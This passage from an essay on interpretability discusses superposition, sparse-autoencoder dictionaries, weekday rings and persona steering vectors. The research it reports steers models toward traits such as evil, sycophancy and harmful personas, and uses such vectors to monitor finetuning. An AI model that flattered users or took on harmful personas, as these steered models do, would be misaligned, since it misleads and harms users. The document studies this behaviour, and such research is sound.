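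Real models have many more dimensions. The residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096, and the dot product of two random unit vectors in that space typically has a magnitude of about 1/√4096, or 1/64. One other feature active at strength 1 therefore changes a reading by only about 0.016. If 100 other features are active at that strength, contributions of opposite sign partly cancel, so the total change is typically about √100/64, or 0.16.

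An active feature would then read about 1 and an inactive one about 0, each give or take 0.16. If a later layer treats any reading above 0.5 as active, noise would push an inactive feature above that threshold about once in 1,400 times. With 100,000 inactive features, this would produce about 70 false positives alongside the 100 active features. Raising the threshold to 0.65 would cut the false positives to about two but would miss roughly one active feature. With ten active features instead of 100, the noise would be only 0.05 and there would be almost no errors.

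These figures assume random directions, and trained models may do better or worse. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) noted in *Toy Models of Superposition* that the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, so there is plenty of room to keep features apart. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says strong overlap is probably unavoidable in language models because their features are correlated. When directions overlap strongly, several sparse combinations can produce the same activation vector, so sparsity alone no longer identifies the right one.

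### The toy models of 2022

Elhage and colleagues wanted to know whether a network would adopt superposition through training alone. They used tiny networks and made-up inputs, so that they knew what the features were. Each input x was a list of n features. Each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise had a random strength between 0 and 1. The network multiplied x by a matrix W to squeeze it into m numbers, then tried to recover the original list with the same matrix transposed:

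x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here b is a list of adjustable constants called biases, and each column of W is the direction for one feature. Training reduced the squared errors, each weighted by its feature's importance.

In one experiment, a network had five dimensions to represent 20 features, each 0.7 times as important as the one before. Without ReLU, the network always kept the five most important features, at right angles to one another, and dropped the rest. With ReLU, it did the same when features were usually present. As features became rarer, it stored more of them, first in pairs pointing in opposite directions and then in more complicated arrangements. Networks with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved similarly. With five features in a plane, the network kept two when all were common, four in opposed pairs when each was absent 80% of the time, and all five, as a pentagon, when each was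 absent 90% of the time.

Their analysis of the case with a single active feature explains these shapes. If that feature has strength 1, the loss is

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(|Wᵢ|² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

where Wᵢ is the direction for feature i, not necessarily of length 1, and Iᵢ is its importance. The first sum is the cost of recording a feature poorly, and the second is the cost of interference. Negative interference costs nothing, because ReLU removes it. This is why opposed pairs are attractive, and vectors at 120 degrees would be too.

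A negative bias also removes small positive interference. In a pentagon, neighbouring vectors are 72 degrees apart, so their dot product is positive. If each vector has length 1.2 and each bias is about −0.45, a feature active at full strength has an output of 1 and its neighbours have outputs of 0. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) treats this filtering as essential to how the toy network recovers its inputs.

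With two features and one dimension, the network can keep the first, keep the second, or store them at opposite ends of the line. If it stores them at opposite ends, it cannot record both at once, because they cancel. As the features became rarer or their relative importance changed, the best solution jumped from one option to another. For three features in a plane, Elhage and colleagues calculated the losses of four arrangements but set aside the one with all three in joint superposition, which is the 120-degree case. Triangles did appear among the shapes they found.

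They cautioned that it is unclear what carries over to real networks. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) returns to the same toy model and distinguishes partial representation, in which the network leaves out some features, from full representation, in which it keeps all of them. In either case, the directions must overlap once the network represents more features than there are dimensions. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, argue that interference also affects the weights, which makes it hard to move from explaining a model's behaviour on one example to explaining the model in general.

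Elhage and colleagues also suggested that a network with superposition is noisily simulating a larger one in which each feature has its own neuron. Those neurons would be parts of the larger network in an ordinary sense, but it doesn't follow that they are parts of the smaller one. A flight simulator can simulate four jet engines without containing any. One could also split the toy model's weights instead of its activations, and *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) takes the model's true mechanisms to be one simple matrix per feature.

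### Whether a learned dictionary of features is unique

Nobody hands researchers a list of the features in a real language model, so they have to infer one. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small second network trained on the first one's activation vectors. For each vector h, it computes a list of strengths, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds h as a weighted sum of directions that it has learned:

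h ≈ z₁e₁ + z₂e₂ + … + constant

A latent is a strength z paired with a direction e, and a dictionary is the set of directions. Training favours accurate reconstruction with few active latents. If the language model has one true list of features and the method works, autoencoders that differ in size or starting point should find the same list, or at least compatible lists.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of dictionary size in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They trained eight autoencoders on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and moved latents from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. Some of these latents improved the smaller autoencoder's reconstruction, so they captured information it had missed. For example, the autoencoder with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", and the one with 768 had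 nothing similar. In all, 657 of the 1,536 latents had no close counterpart among the 768.

Small dictionaries are incomplete, but large ones can give combinations of features their own latents. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary could have six latents, one for each colour and shape, and activate two of them for a blue square. A larger one could have nine latents, one for each combination, and activate only one. Training favours the larger dictionary because it activates fewer latents, even though it represents no additional features.

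To see whether this happens in practice, Leask and colleagues trained another autoencoder, with 2,304 latents, on the 49,152 directions of a large dictionary. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into pieces for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of such pieces, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the decomposition explained only about 55% of the variance in the directions, so these pieces may not fully account for the Einstein latent.

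Autoencoders trained from different random seeds also learn different dictionaries. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They matched the latents of the two dictionaries as closely as possible and counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner. In dictionaries of about 32,000 latents for a feed-forward layer of Pythia 160M, 42% of latents were shared. In dictionaries of 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Even with nine seeds, about 35% of the Pythia latents appeared in only one dictionary, and many of these were easy to interpret.

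The figures depend on the method. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement with an older type of autoencoder, and earlier studies of smaller dictionaries for GPT-2 had reported over 90% agreement. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2's residual stream, each with 16,384 latents. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most latents reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none.

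The latents that reappeared across runs also mattered much more. Gerasimov and colleagues disabled a number of these stable latents and four times as many unstable ones, because unstable ones are active less often. Disabling the stable latents still damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions more. The unstable latents often responded to superficial patterns such as fragments of words. Their directions were still not random, because those from one run lay in largely the same region of the activation space as those from another, although each run divided that region differently.

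This is probably the best evidence that GPT-2 has a definite set of features, though it is stronger for some features than for others. But the comparison holds the dictionary size fixed, and Leask and colleagues showed that changing the size changes the list of features. Runs could also agree because of biases in the method they share. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, earlier work had shown that autoencoders trained on an untrained, randomly initialized transformer can also yield plausible-looking features.

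Disagreement is just as hard to interpret, because autoencoders can fail even when there is a true list of features to find. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) created four features with directions at right angles in 50 dimensions and trained an autoencoder with four latents on them. When the features occurred independently, it recovered all four perfectly. When the second feature occurred only together with the first, the first feature's latent did not activate whenever the second was present, and the second feature's latent added both directions to the reconstruction. The reconstruction is just as good this way, with one fewer active latent.

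They call this absorption, and it happens in real models too. In one autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, a latent that seemed to detect words starting with S did not respond to "short". A latent for the word "short" responded instead, and its direction included a small component of the "starts with S" direction. When they removed that component, disabling the "short" latent no longer had much effect on the model's spelling. Absorption appeared in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It differs from feature splitting, in which a broad latent such as "starts with L" is replaced by separate latents for uppercase and lowercase L. *Tree SAE* (2026) still uses their first-letter test to measure both.

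The example with four features has no superposition, so absorption is a fault of the method. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that if separate runs disagree, they can't all be recovering the true features. Such disagreement leaves open whether there are any true features to recover.

One response is to make the features easier to find. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes work that retrains a language model together with its autoencoder while keeping the dictionary's directions nearly at right angles to one another, so that each activation vector has a unique decomposition. But the retraining changes the model, so the result doesn't show that the original model had distinct features.

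Someone who thinks features are parts could reply that the division doesn't have to be unique. An activation vector is a sum, like the mass of a pile of sand, so we should expect many good ways to divide it. This is a fair point, but a grain of sand counts as a part for other reasons, such as having its own location. The main evidence that features are the right pieces is that a dictionary containing them reconstructs the vector well. If another dictionary reconstructs it equally well, that evidence doesn't favour either.

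### Features that need more than one dimension

So far each feature has had a single direction, but Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) argued in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that some features need more. Any two-dimensional feature can be written as two numbers, so they needed a way to tell features that really are two-dimensional from pairs of simpler ones. They call a feature reducible if some choice of axes splits it into features that are statistically independent, or into features that are never active together. A city's location could be reducible in the first way, into latitude and longitude, and a dog's breed could be reducible in the second. If no choice of axes splits a feature in either way, it is irreducible.

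"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" looks for irreducible features by grouping similar directions in the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the activation vectors for the days of the week formed a circle in calendar order, and so did those for the months. The paper also describes tasks, such as adding days to a weekday, in which Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B seemed to compute with these circles. It therefore revises the superposition hypothesis to treat an activation vector as a sum of many sparse features, some of which need a plane or a larger space instead of a line.

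Features that need a plane rather than a single direction help to explain why dictionaries differ. An autoencoder can only cover a circle with a set of separate directions, and many sets will work. Gerasimov and colleagues describe a 2026 argument by Bhalla and others that different seeds should therefore give different decompositions of the same multidimensional concept. If so, the plane is a better candidate for a natural piece of the activation space than any direction in it.

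But it is not clear whether the points on the circle between Monday and Tuesday, for example, represent anything in between. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in *Spokes, not a Ring*, working mainly with Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a smooth ring through the average activation vectors for the seven days and moved the model's activations around it in equal steps. In an early layer, the output hardly changed near each day and then changed quickly on the way to the next. In a late layer, the change was smoother, which may be why earlier work had found a continuous ring.

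They then looked for something that the gaps between days could represent. Mentioning a time of day in the prompt shifted the vector around the ring by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Words about the weather produced similar shifts. Moving the vector halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move off the ring, in the direction associated with early or late times, changed it by one to two hours.

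When a prompt was evenly balanced between two days, the vector stayed close to one day's spoke and moved 21 to 27% closer to the centre of the ring. If the model recorded "Monday or Tuesday" as half of each, the vector should lie between the two spokes. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the ring consists of seven discrete states. They caution that the meaning of low sensitivity is uncertain, that the output scores for the weekday names explain much of the step-like pattern, and that a continuous concept such as colour might behave differently.

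The seven weekday directions still span a plane, so this result doesn't make the weekday a one-dimensional feature. But it does make the individual directions look less like parts of the network. They resemble the settings of a washing machine's dial. The dial is a part of the machine, but each setting is a position of the dial rather than another part.

### Whether overlap rules out parthood

Features in superposition share dimensions, but this does not by itself prevent them from being distinct parts of the network. The argument that it does assumes that distinct parts never share what they are made of. That assumption is false, since two terraced houses share a wall and both are parts of the street. Standard mereology allows parts to overlap, as long as supplementation holds.

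Committees can overlap even more. Three members of a parliament, Ann, Ben and Chloe, can form seven different committees, counting committees of one, so committees can outnumber members just as features can outnumber dimensions. Two committees can also have the same members and still be distinct, if one oversees housing and the other finance. Most directions involve every coordinate of the stream, so committees with the same members are the closest parallel to features, and they show that even complete overlap isn't enough to rule out parthood.

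Suppose Ann and Ben form one committee and Ben and Chloe another. If both committees are meeting in the same room, someone looking through the window sees the same three people as if a single committee of all three were meeting, and would need the minutes to tell the difference. A later layer of a transformer is in a similar position, because it receives only the running total, with no record of which features were added to it.

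Neural assemblies are a closer comparison. An assembly is a group of nerve cells that tend to fire together because they excite one another, and one cell can belong to several assemblies. Sharkey and colleagues note that researchers have found single neurons in both brains and artificial networks that respond to several kinds of feature. Shared cells can cause something like interference. If three assemblies consist of cells 1 and 2, cells 2 and 3, and cells 1 and 3, activating any two assemblies makes all three cells fire, so the third assembly seems to be active as well.

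An assembly can still reasonably be considered a part of the brain, because its cells and their connections are there even when it is silent. If it has some cells of its own, a surgeon could in principle remove those and leave the other assemblies intact. Two directions that both use every coordinate have no coordinates of their own. We can delete the stream's component along a, but in the plane this also lowers the reading of b from 1 to 0.75. For two typical random directions in 4,096 dimensions, deleting one lowers the other's reading by only about 0.02%. Overlap is therefore a matter of degree, and in a large model any two features may be distinct for most practical purposes, even though thousands of them together are not.

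Sound waves can overlap completely, as when two notes fill the same room, and they can also cancel. A rope shows why they might still count as parts. If someone sends an upward pulse from one end and a matching downward pulse from the other, the rope is flat for a moment when they meet. Unlike a rope at rest, it is still moving, and both pulses then emerge and carry on. The state of the rope, including its motion, therefore preserves the difference between two pulses and none. When a, b and c cancel in the stream, no such difference remains at that position and layer. A later layer could recover the features only if the vectors at other positions had retained information about them.

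Whirlpools are a better comparison for someone who wants to say that features are parts. Two whirlpools that spin in opposite directions can cancel each other when they meet, and nobody concludes that they were never parts of the river. But once they have cancelled, there are no whirlpools at that spot. If features are like this, a text that is French, legal and rude leaves none of the three features in the stream, and the amount of a feature present must be its reading. The state determines the readings, but they can't vary independently, because adding b always lowers the reading of a. If the amount is instead the strength with which the network added the feature, the amounts can vary independently, but the state doesn't determine them. When the directions are at right angles, the reading and the strength are the same number, and a feature passes both halves of the test. In superposition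 the two numbers can differ, and neither passes both halves unless something limits which features can occur together. For a language model, that limit comes largely from the text it processes, whereas spark plugs stay distinct whatever the engine is doing.

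## What steering a direction shows about its status

Someone who thinks directions are parts can grant that features overlap and still argue from the effects directions have. Adding the sycophancy vector to a model's activations makes the model flatter its users more, and subtracting it has the opposite effect. Things inside a machine that affect its behavior, such as pistons, are usually parts of it. Steering experiments can show that directions affect a model's behavior, but this doesn't settle whether they are parts, because properties of a whole can also affect its behavior.

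### Extracting a persona direction

In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) automated the subtraction of averages, so that a researcher needs only a description of the trait in words. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, reused the method, which has four steps:

1. A strong language model turns the description into five pairs of system prompts, which are standing instructions placed before a conversation. One prompt in each pair asks for the trait and the other tries to suppress it. The same model writes 40 questions likely to bring the trait out and a guide for scoring the answers.
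2. The model under study answers half of the questions under both kinds of prompt. The other half are for testing.
3. Researchers average the activation vectors at a given layer over the tokens of each answer.
4. They average the results over all the answers that show the trait, do the same for the answers that suppress it, and take the difference.

For the trait "evil", one question is what to do after finding a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash. The model might advise keeping the money under one prompt and returning it under the other. Both groups of answers are about wallets, so most of the wallets' effect on the activations cancels in the subtraction. The difference in character remains, along with any other systematic difference between the groups, such as length or tone. Another language model usually scores each answer from 0 to 100. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*,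 Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) kept only answers that were coherent and expressed the intended trait.

To steer the model, researchers then add αv at one layer while the model writes its answer.

### What steering achieves

Chen and colleagues studied traits such as evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts) in models including Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. According to Moskvoretskii and colleagues, researchers can also use persona vectors to monitor finetuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) and to filter out unsafe training data. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) cites Chen and colleagues' work as evidence that training after the initial stage can push a model's character along these directions, often in unexpected ways.

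Feng and colleagues extracted vectors for ten traits and scored answers to the test questions at several steering strengths. Four of the ten show the range of results:

| Trait | α = −1 | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

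The model already scored near the top of the scale for dependability, so adding that vector had no effect, although subtracting it did. Feng and colleagues attribute the weak effect on self-interest to safety training. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) reports a similar pattern across 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. Nine traits useful for carrying out tasks, such as resourcefulness, were already strong and barely changed, while hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy rose the most.

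Such scores don't show that the direction matters, because strong steering in any direction might change how a model answers. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, controlled for this with random directions. They computed a mean-difference direction that separates questions a model can't answer correctly from questions it can, and steered three models toward the "can't answer" end. Among questions that a model had answered wrongly and inconsistently, the share of "I don't know" answers rose by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points. Random directions that disturbed unrelated text just as much raised the share by only 7, 9 and 1 points. Being unable to answer isn't a persona trait, but the experiment shows that steering along a mean difference can change a model's answers more than steering along an arbitrary direction.

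*The Assistant Axis* extends the method from single traits to whole characters. Lu and colleagues prompted Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 roles, from editor to oracle, and collected 1,200 answers for each. For each role that a model played convincingly, they averaged the activations to get a role vector. They then subtracted the average of these role vectors from the average activation for the model's ordinary answers. The difference, the Assistant Axis, measures how far the model is from its default character.

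Pushing the models away from the Assistant end made them more likely to take on other identities. When Qwen was prompted to act as an economist, its answers normally still described it as a language model developed in China, but after steering they gave its birthplace as São Paulo. Without steering, prompts that assign a harmful persona produced harmful answers 65 to 89% of the time, depending on the model. Pushing the models toward the Assistant end reduced that rate significantly.

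Lu and colleagues also tried a gentler intervention, which acts only when the component along the axis falls below a threshold τ:

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

With h = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the dot product is 2. If τ is 3, the formula adds one v, giving (2.6, 1.8), whose dot product with v is 3. If τ is 1, the formula leaves h unchanged. Applying the formula in Qwen and Llama cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and threshold by comparing many settings on these same tests, so the results may be somewhat better than they would be on new tests.

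Experiments also start from the model's behaviour and measure its activations. Activations drifted away from the Assistant end in conversations about a user's emotional troubles or the model's own awareness, but stayed near it in coding conversations. *Neural Transparency* (2025) reports that readings along its persona vector rose roughly linearly when system prompts asked for a trait at five graded levels.

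### Heating a gas

Researchers can change the component along a direction v and see the behaviour change, or change the behaviour and see the component change. A piston passes both kinds of test, and so does the temperature of a gas. Heating the gas in a sealed tank raises its pressure, and cooling it lowers the pressure again. Several kinds of thermometer agree on the temperature, and an engineer can use it to predict when the tank will burst. Temperature is therefore real by the considerations Craver offers for telling real components from fictions, even though nobody would list it among the parts of the tank or the gas.

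Steering by adding v changes every coordinate of the stream where v is non-zero, which usually means all of them, just as heating a gas changes the motion of molecules throughout the tank. The intervention by Lu and colleagues works like a thermostat that switches on the heating when a room gets too cold. A thermostat controls a property of the room, and their formula likewise refers only to a property of h, the size of its dot product with v.

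A steering experiment establishes what the residual stream does after a vector is added, but not that the vector remains a distinct unit within it, because later layers receive only the new total. The defender might answer that researchers add and remove a definite vector, as a mechanic fits and removes a piston. But we can also describe something as added or removed when it isn't a separate component. In the eighteenth century, many chemists thought a hot iron bar contained more of a fluid called caloric, when in fact heating gives the bar more energy without adding an ingredient.

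Steering is also evidence about what causes the flattery rather than what realizes it, because the flattery comes after the change, whereas a realizer and what it realizes occur together. So even if directions were parts, a defender of dimensioned realization would need more evidence than steering provides.

The causal results still rule out the view that v is only a convenient label with no bearing on how the model works, but they leave open whether v is a part or a property.

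### Whether a trait has one direction

If directions were parts, we would expect different methods to find the same one. The results are mixed. Lu and colleagues also applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, to their role vectors. In the middle layer of each model, this direction had a cosine similarity of more than 0.71 with the Assistant Axis, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The two directions were about equally effective in the researchers' interventions.

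Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, compared the same two methods for five traits, including politeness and agreeableness, and found similarities between −0.54 and 0.32. The results probably differ because Lu and colleagues analysed averages for whole roles, in which the effects of topic and wording had mostly cancelled out, while Venkatesh and Kurapath analysed activations for single prompts, which vary for many reasons besides the trait.

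Changing the prompts seems to do less harm. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted three "evil" vectors from the base version of OLMo-3-7B, before any training as an assistant, one each from character descriptions, dialogues and stories. Each vector increased evil answers in all three formats, by about 10 to 13 points on average from a baseline of 1.6, though the dialogue vector's effect on stories was not statistically significant. But some behaviours have no common direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) argues that steering works poorly when the differences for individual pairs of examples point in different directions, because their average then represents none of them well.

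A trait also has a separate vector at each layer. Lu and colleagues computed the Assistant Axis layer by layer, and found that the threshold method had to act on several layers at once, eight in Qwen and sixteen in Llama. The layer that works best varies between models. Zeng and colleagues most often got the largest effects at layer 20 in Qwen3-8B and layer 15 in gpt-oss-20b. Steering at each layer separately doesn't show that a trait's directions belong together. Someone who thinks directions are parts of the network could compare them to cross-sections of a cable, but those belong together because continuous copper connects them. For the directions, someone would have to show that the network carries the trait from one layer to the next.

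### Reading a trait and changing it

The best direction for detecting a trait may not be the best for altering it. Suppose the average sycophantic and honest activations differ by (1, 1), and within each group the two coordinates vary independently, with variances of 4 and 1. Taking the dot product with (1, 1) separates the group averages by 2, with a variance of 5 in each group. Taking it with (0.25, 1), which gives less weight to the noisier coordinate, reduces the separation to 1.25 but also reduces the variance to 1.25. The squared separation divided by the variance rises from 0.8 to 1.25, so (0.25, 1) is better for telling the groups apart. Moving from one average to the other still requires adding (1, 1).

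Sadeghi and Becker tested a range of directions between these two extremes in versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, adjusting each push so that all of them disturbed unrelated text equally. They tested both truthfulness and sentiment, and in 59 of the 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best steering direction was closer to the plain difference of averages than the best reading direction was. The best reading direction steered sentiment about as well as the plain difference did, but it had only 21 to 64% of the plain difference's steering effect for truthfulness.

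They didn't test persona traits, but there are signs of the same gap between reading and steering for those traits. According to *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026), Frising and Balcells found that directions for the Big Five personality dimensions were effective for reading but weaker for steering. In *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (2026), steering a base model up along a trait's vector lowered its score for that trait on a personality questionnaire. The best layers for reading and steering can also differ. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) places them seven layers apart in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that also handles images and sound.

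This gap is compatible with the claim that directions are parts, because the same part can be measured in one way and changed in another. A mechanic may judge a piston's wear by listening to the engine and replace the piston with a spanner. The two vectors in the example are also related, since one can calculate the best reading direction from the difference of averages and the variances. But the variances depend on which texts a researcher samples. If the first coordinate were less noisy in a new sample, the best reading direction would turn toward (1, 1) even though the network hadn't changed. Anyone who says that the sycophancy direction is a part of the network has to specify which direction that is, and the network's weights alone don't determine it.

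### Different vectors with the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that behaviour can't single out one steering vector, even in principle. Suppose later layers use only the dot product of a two-dimensional stream with (1, 1). Adding v = (0.6, 0.8) to the stream raises this dot product by 1.4, but so does adding (1.4, 0) or (0, 1.4). These vectors differ from v only by multiples of (1, −1), which don't affect later layers.

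For a real model, the effect of a small push v on the output scores is approximately Jv, where the matrix J contains the rate at which each score changes with each coordinate of the stream. If Jv₀ = 0, then adding any multiple of v₀ to v leaves this effect unchanged. The algebra is correct, but a suitable nonzero v₀ may not exist. A model has far more output scores than dimensions in its stream, so it could respond at least slightly to every direction. J also changes from prompt to prompt, and Jv₀ would have to be zero for all of them.

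One experiment steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with a vector v and added random vectors at right angles to it. Automatic classifiers gave the outputs nearly the same scores for the trait as without the added vectors, with an average difference of about 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. A separate test used added vectors as long as v and measured the change in the model's raw scores for the next token. Steering Qwen toward formality moved these scores by a distance of 43.7, and the added vector moved them by a further 40.9. For truthfulness, the added vector had the larger effect, 118.2 against 113.1. The added vectors therefore changed the output considerably, but the trait classifiers mostly didn't detect the changes.

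This result is weaker than the title suggests, and it fits well with the idea that the trait depends on a property. Every vector in the test had the same component along v, because adding a vector at right angles to v doesn't change that component. If the component along v is what changes the trait, many different vectors should work equally well, just as many different objects that weigh a kilogram balance the same scale.

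Stronger evidence comes from vectors that don't share a large component. Moskvoretskii and colleagues traced persona vectors through the training of OLMo-3-7B and could extract them after only 0.22% of its initial training. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with their counterparts from the end of initial training. They still steered the finished assistant, though later vectors generally had larger effects. If only the component along the later vector mattered, an early vector of the same length should have about 30% of the later vector's effect.

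*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports that the vectors for five traits, including autonomy, persistence and deference, were nearly at right angles to one another, with a largest similarity of 0.086. They still changed behaviour in much the same way, which the paper describes as a shift along a single axis of agency. This is consistent with directions being parts of the network, since different parts can have the same effect, as when a driver slows a car by braking or by lifting off the accelerator. But it undermines the step from "adding this vector makes the model more deferential" to "this vector is where the model's deference is". A vector could also have that effect without being part of the network, just as a headwind slows a car without being part of the car.

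### Steering several traits at once

Steering vectors add exactly within the residual stream. The sum h + αv + βw is the same whichever vector is added first, and splitting one vector in two or combining several into one does not change it. By Wimsatt's conditions, the position of the activation vector is therefore an aggregate of the added vectors. The same does not follow for a trait, because normalization and nonlinear layers come between the stream and the behaviour.

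If RMSNorm is applied to the same h = (2, 1), the reading along v is 1.26. Adding 3v raises it to 1.39, and adding another 3v raises it only to 1.40, about a seventh of the first increase. The reading can never exceed √2, or about 1.41, however much of v is added. Different vectors also affect one another's readings. Adding 3w after 3v, where w = (−0.8, 0.6) is at right angles to v, lowers the reading along v from 1.39 to 1.31. The effect is tiny when steering is weak. Adding a vector at right angles to h makes the result only 0.5% longer than h if the added vector is a tenth as long as h, but 28% longer if it is eight tenths as long, and every other reading shrinks accordingly.

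Feng and colleagues provide the best evidence that the effects of steering on traits add. They steered models and had them respond to scenarios based on a standard personality questionnaire. As the steering coefficient α went from −1 to 2, scores on the matching dimension rose almost in a straight line, with correlations above 0.9 for most vectors. Adding the outgoing and compassionate vectors raised both extraversion and agreeableness. Subtracting the compassionate vector from the outgoing one kept extraversion high and lowered agreeableness.

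Zeng and colleagues tested combinations more systematically and got more mixed results. They steered Qwen3-8B with vectors for all 171 pairs of 19 general traits, applying each vector at the greatest strength they had used for it alone. In 64 pairs, both traits scored at least 50 out of 100 and stayed within 20 points of their separate scores. In 67 pairs, one trait remained strong while the other lost more than 20 points, and in the remaining 40, both lost more than 20.

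All 40 of these joint collapses occurred among the 120 pairs in which the model showed neither trait strongly without steering. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) likewise reports that simply summing several vectors often causes interference.

These findings may differ largely because of steering strength. Two vectors at full strength usually push the model further from its normal activations than either does alone, so some of the collapses may have little to do with the particular traits. Pairing each trait vector with a random vector of the same length would help separate the two explanations, but Zeng and colleagues ran no random controls. The angles between the vectors probably matter too. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* cites work in which summing succeeded when the vectors were nearly at right angles, and other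 work in which the Big Five directions were not independent. Effects seem to add approximately for modest pushes and some pairs of traits, but often fail to add for strong pushes.

Approximate addition is weak evidence that directions are parts, because almost any smooth relationship looks like a straight line over a short enough range. It also doesn't determine which directions would be the parts. Feng and colleagues could have used "outgoing plus compassionate" and "outgoing minus compassionate" as their two basic vectors and predicted the same scores, since every combination of the original pair is also a combination of the new one.

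Interference between steering vectors isn't evidence against the directions being parts of the network, because an engine's power isn't the sum of separate contributions from its parts either. But an engineer can identify a piston without measuring the engine's power, while we can't tell from the scores of a model's answers whether its later layers process each steering vector as a unit.

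## The flat account: both properties belong to one system

The temperature of a gas affects its pressure without being one of its parts. The component of an activation vector along the sycophancy direction v may affect a model's behaviour in the same way, as a property of something and not as a piece of it. That favours the flat account, on which a trait and its realizer belong to the same thing. The argument has four premises:

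1. A dimensioned realizer of a model's trait is a property of one or more proper parts of the model.
2. A direction is not an individual with properties and causal powers of its own, so it is not a part that could have such a realizer.
3. Having a component of a given size along a direction is a property of the system.
4. The persona trait is a property of the same system.

The conclusion is that if having a component of that size realizes the trait, the realizer and the trait belong to one system.

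The conclusion follows from premises 3 and 4 alone. Premises 1 and 2 rule out a rival account, on which directions are parts of a model the way atoms are parts of a diamond. The conclusion does not establish a full flat account, which also requires the powers of the two properties to match.

### Testing the premises

Premise 1 is true by definition if dimensioned realization is purely a relation between parts and wholes, as Endicott recommends. But the parts need not be directions. Even if no direction is a part of the network, its layers or pieces of its weights might be, and their properties could still realize the trait. So premises 1 and 2 together exclude only the dimensioned account in which properties of directions realize the trait.

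Premise 2 is hard to deny if a direction is a geometric line, since lines have no causal powers. Someone might answer that a direction is a subsystem, like an animal's circulatory system. Wilson's 2004 survey discusses a strict test for cognitive subsystems by the philosopher Jack Lyons. A piece of hardware passes if it performs its task without relying on other cognitive functions, performs no other cognitive task, and contains no smaller part that could perform the task. The hardware that holds the component along v is normally all the coordinates of the stream. Those coordinates also hold the components along every other direction, so they fail the second condition.

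Wilson points out that the test casts doubt on any capacity that is spread across a network, so it may be too strict. Directions still wouldn't count as parts under a looser test, because the subsystem would then be the whole set of coordinates, and extending 2 units along v would be one of its properties.

Premise 3 is true, but suspiciously easy to establish. If the activation vector at layer 32 and position 57 has a dot product of 2 with v, then the model has the property of having such a vector at that layer and position. By the same reasoning, a person whose leg is broken has the property of having a broken leg, and a diamond has the property of having bonded atoms. If this rewording were enough, anyone could turn a dimensioned realizer into a flat one.

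An activation vector may itself be a short-lived part of the running machine. Someone who thinks so can agree that a direction isn't a part and that having a component along it is a property. But she will say that the property belongs primarily to the activation vector, and to the model only derivatively, as a person has a fracture because their leg is fractured. On that view the realizer is a property of a part, so the realization is dimensioned rather than flat. Premise 2 doesn't block this reply, because it is about directions, not activation vectors.

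### What has the trait

Premise 4 requires the trait and the component to have the same bearer. But people call several different things sycophantic, and none of them has a component along v in the straightforward way that an activation vector does:

| Possible bearer | Can it be sycophantic? | Does it have a component along v? |
|---|---|---|
| Activation vector at one position and layer | no | yes |
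| Model that is not running | yes | no |
| Running model | yes | many, one for each position and layer |
| Conversation | only in the sense that it contains flattery | many, spread over the model's turns |
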